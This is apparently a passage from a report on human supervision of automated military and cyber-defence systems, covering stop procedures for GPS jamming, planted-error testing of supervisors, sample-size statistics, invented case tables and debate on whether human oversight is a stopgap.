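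Taking reversible actions before irreversible ones, such as isolating a computer before wiping it, helps when the supervisor notices a mistake late. However, a real intruder's files then stay on the computer longer, and somebody has to come back to wipe it. Designers should also check that people can reverse many actions at once. For example, a team that can reconnect one laptop in five minutes should also rehearse reconnecting 500.

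### A second source and a second way to stop

An independent source of information protects the supervisor from repeating the machine's mistake. The Patriot crew needed a view of the wider air traffic. A cyber analyst may only need to phone the supply office and ask whether someone is moving files. Each check takes time, and a second sensor costs money and can't cover everything the first one covers.

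A stop command that works when the main link fails helps a supervisor who knows what to do but can't get the order through. The American military uses one in its GPS jamming exercises. A pilot in danger can say "stop buzzer" to air traffic control or on the emergency frequency, and controllers then ask the military to stop jamming. The call works without GPS and can be made on more than one channel.

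It also gives the controllers information they previously lacked. *GPS, ADS-B may be out in Southeast during 'interference tests'*, from AOPA, an American pilots' association, reports that pilots had declared emergencies during earlier exercises, but the jamming continued because controllers didn't realise it was the cause.

The authority to stop a test has been another weakness. Niles reports in *GPS Jamming Tests Frustrate Pilots, Controllers* that some controllers complained they had been told not to request a stop and to guide the affected aircraft instead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that controllers can stop the tests, but that upper management automatically reviews each request. Such reviews are reasonable because each stop interrupts an exercise, but a controller who expects to have to justify a request may wait too long to make it.

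On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed on its way to collect a patient in New Mexico, killing all four people on board, as Fear of Landing's *GPS Jamming, Stop Buzzer, and the Crash Near Sierra Blanca* (2026) recounts. FlightSafety quotes the preliminary accident report as saying that the US military was jamming GPS around the area at the time. The report does not establish whether the jamming contributed to the crash. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* reports that Dr. Humphreys, an expert there, thinks this was probably "cover jamming", which the Army uses to drown out test signals that could mislead civilian aircraft. If he is right, jamming intended as a safety measure was creating a hazard.

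Outsiders can't judge how well the stop call works. The FAA's *Stop Buzzer Procedures for GPS Interference Missions* (2020) is available only on the agency's internal network. A speaker quoted by AIN (2021) said that the FAA counts the calls, but he was unsure how often jamming occurred. Even with the count, outsiders could therefore learn little about how often pilots who needed a stop got one.

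In war, an enemy could imitate such a call to switch off a jammer. Requiring a code prevents this but delays the shutdown and excludes civilians without the code.

### Review afterwards

Review can find errors that repeat, or that nobody noticed at the time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the person who corrects single outputs as they appear from developers, who study weeks of data and retrain the system, and compliance officers, who enforce the rules. A supervisor who keeps rejecting alerts about the same water tanker needs a way to report the error to the developers. Reviewers should also examine a sample of cases in which the machine did nothing, since these produce no complaints. Review takes analysts' time and comes too late to help anyone harmed by the first mistake.

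Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who oversees what. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible and that each might leave the work to the other. OpenAI had a similar weakness before the attack on Hugging Face, when different teams each had only part of the information.

### Signs of thin supervision

Five measures help to distinguish real supervision from thin supervision:

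- time to intervene
- actions the machine completes before a stop takes effect
- share of planted errors the supervisor catches
- share of her interventions that were right
- workload in the busiest hour

The average time taken to stop a system can hide the slowest stops. If nine stops in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes ten minutes, the mean is only 87 seconds. A commander should look at the slowest stops, and should also count the completed actions from the logs, because some systems keep working through a queue after someone presses the stop button.

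A system's accuracy is a poor guide to its supervisor's workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases.

Managers often use the override rate instead, because it is easy to collect, but a low rate is ambiguous. Suppose two supervisors each override 10 of 1,000 actions, a rate of 1%. The first supervisor's machine made 10 mistakes, and the supervisor caught them all. The second supervisor's machine made 100, and the supervisor missed 90. Planted errors would distinguish the two supervisors, because the first would catch nearly all of them and the second about a tenth.

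A supervisor may also override rarely because overriding is bad for her career. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of the machine's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm a supervisor's career, and that training include cases where the machine is known to be wrong. But a high override rate isn't a good sign either if she is reconnecting computers that an intruder controls, so the share of correct interventions matters.

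### Planting errors

The best evidence from daily use comes from airports, where X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener notices. British regulations provide for this in cabin baggage screening, and the technology company QinetiQ has supported it for more than 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Screeners also see apparent threats more often because of the added images, which helps them stay alert.

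In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The machines added an image to 2.9% of bags and immediately showed the screener whether a suspicious item was a planted one. Buser and colleagues compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

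However, the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, probably because some of the planted images were unrealistically easy. A supervisor's score on planted errors is therefore more useful for comparing people or spotting a decline than for estimating how many real errors she will catch.

The airport also had trouble telling good screeners from very good ones. About 100 images each were enough for a rough ranking while the average score was below 90%. As scores rose, the differences between screeners shrank, and by the last six months a highly reliable ranking would have required 728 images each, more than any screener had seen. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%.

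A commander who only needs to know whether a supervisor meets a standard can use a smaller test. Suppose she faces 29 independent planted errors and catches every one. If she really caught only 90% of such errors, the chance of this perfect score would be

**0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047**

If she were any worse, the chance would be even lower, so we can say with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of errors like these.

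*Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) explains that NASA uses the same number for inspectors who look for cracks in spacecraft parts. The result applies only to flaws of one chosen size. The inspectors must also examine sound parts. A supervisor's test needs sound actions too, or she could pass by cancelling everything. To show with the same confidence that she wrongly intervenes in no more than 1% of sound cases, she would have to leave all of 299 sound actions alone.

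A supervisor who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so failing the test doesn't prove that she catches fewer than 90%. A test that allows one miss in 46 errors gives the same confidence.

It is also hard to make the tests independent. Showing 29 copies of the same decoy on one quiet afternoon amounts to little more than one test. The errors should vary and come on different shifts, including busy ones and the last hour of the night.

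A perfect score covers only the errors that someone thought to plant. Inviting outsiders to trick the system and studying records of near misses elsewhere can add errors that its designers would not think of. The test will still omit some errors, and the 29 successes can't be used to estimate what percentage of those would be caught.

Planted errors must also be harmless. For example, the analyst's screen can show a mistaken isolation without the software disconnecting anyone. Frequent tests can teach people to dismiss real alarms, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026. The supervisor should treat every alarm as real until she has responded, and then be told immediately whether it was planted. Some tests should also be covert, because people may relax once the system tells them an alarm wasn't planted.

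### Three invented systems

The table gives invented results for three systems: a coastal surveillance system that alerts patrol boats, isolation software on an air base, and a jammer that protects a convoy from drones. Supervisors intervened within the listed times in 95% of drills.

| Measure | Coastal surveillance | Air base isolation software | Convoy jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm is permanent | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 seconds |
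| Time to intervene | 6 minutes | 3 minutes by day, 25 at night | 70 seconds |
| Actions before a stop | 2 alerts | 6 isolations by day, 20 at night | 7,000 signal changes |
| Planted errors caught | 29 of 29 false alerts, 3 of 29 missed boats | 29 of 29 by day, 19 of 29 at night | 8 of 29 |
| Interventions that were right | 46 of 50 | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of busiest hour spent working | 60% | 70% by day, 95% at night | 30% |

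The coastal supervisor has control over false alerts, because she catches them and can recall a patrol boat with 14 minutes to spare. She has little control over boats the software misses, because they never appear on her screen. The navy could send an aircraft to search random stretches of water where the software has flagged nothing, but those flying hours would be taken from other patrols.

Supervision at the air base is effective by day but weak at night, when one analyst covers two bases. The software isolates two computers a minute but halts after 20, so the night figure is 20 rather than 50. The commander could hire another analyst, or limit the software at night to actions whose review can safely wait until morning. The second option costs less but gives a night-time intruder more freedom. SecODD, the South Korean proposal, similarly withdraws an agent's authority when people can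 no longer override it in time.

The commander should also measure how the software affects the base's work. QinetiQ evaluated agents for Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme by whether users of a simulated military network could still complete their missions. It compared results with and without an attack, so it could detect agents that did harm even when there was no attack. It then tested the best agent in a more realistic environment and found gaps between the two environments. These were tests of agents in artificial environments, and QinetiQ listed how agents and human operators work together as an area that needs more research.

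The jammer's supervisor has plenty of spare time, and nine of her ten interventions were right, but she catches only 8 of 29 planted errors and needs 70 seconds to stop harm that becomes permanent in ten seconds. She can end a long run of bad jamming but can't supervise single transmissions, so for those the army has to test the limits on what the jammer may jam. Engineers could play recordings of ambulance radios and other civilian signals to the jammer and check that it never jams them. If it jammed none of 299 varied recordings, they could say with 95% confidence that it wrongly jams no more than 1% of signals like those.

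### Is a human check only a sticking plaster?

LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post from a British AI security programme, calls human oversight a necessary but insufficient temporary safeguard, because people may be too slow for more autonomous systems and oversight "can't catch what it can't see". The post recommends inherently robust systems that engineers have stress-tested in realistic conditions.

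The coastal and convoy examples support this criticism, and a commander who uses the supervisor as an excuse not to test the machine deserves it. Many civilian developers also rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. But stress tests, like planted errors, cover only what testers think of. A supervisor with her own information may catch something that no tester imagined, as Petrov did in 1983. LASR in effect accepts this, since it wants to keep human oversight as one part of a broader approach.

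### Do limits help a faster opponent?

Scherrenburg writes that a quicker command cycle can give a force an operational advantage. An opponent who skips staged release and review will sometimes act first, and a defender's caution can then lead to deaths.

Standing limits hardly slow the machine, and review happens after it has acted. Staged release causes delay, but the delay can be worthwhile. At 11 updates a day, a company sends out about 4,000 a year. If one of them would crash customers' computers, and the first group to receive it would reveal the fault, staging is worthwhile when the crash would do more than 4,000 times as much harm as delaying one ordinary update. CrowdStrike's outage probably meets that condition. Staging may not be worthwhile for an urgent defence against an attack already under way, so a commander needs a faster route for emergencies, preferably restricted to actions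 that people can reverse.

An opponent that puts no limits on its software may respond sooner, but it also suffers from the software's mistakes, which could include disconnecting its own headquarters. Whether the opponent gains overall depends on how often such mistakes happen, and armed forces have good reason to keep those figures secret.

The objection is strongest against caps, because an attacker can infect more computers at once than the capped software can handle. The software could raise its own cap when a second, independent sensor confirms the attack, and confirmation might take seconds. However, the attacker would then have a reason to deceive that sensor too.
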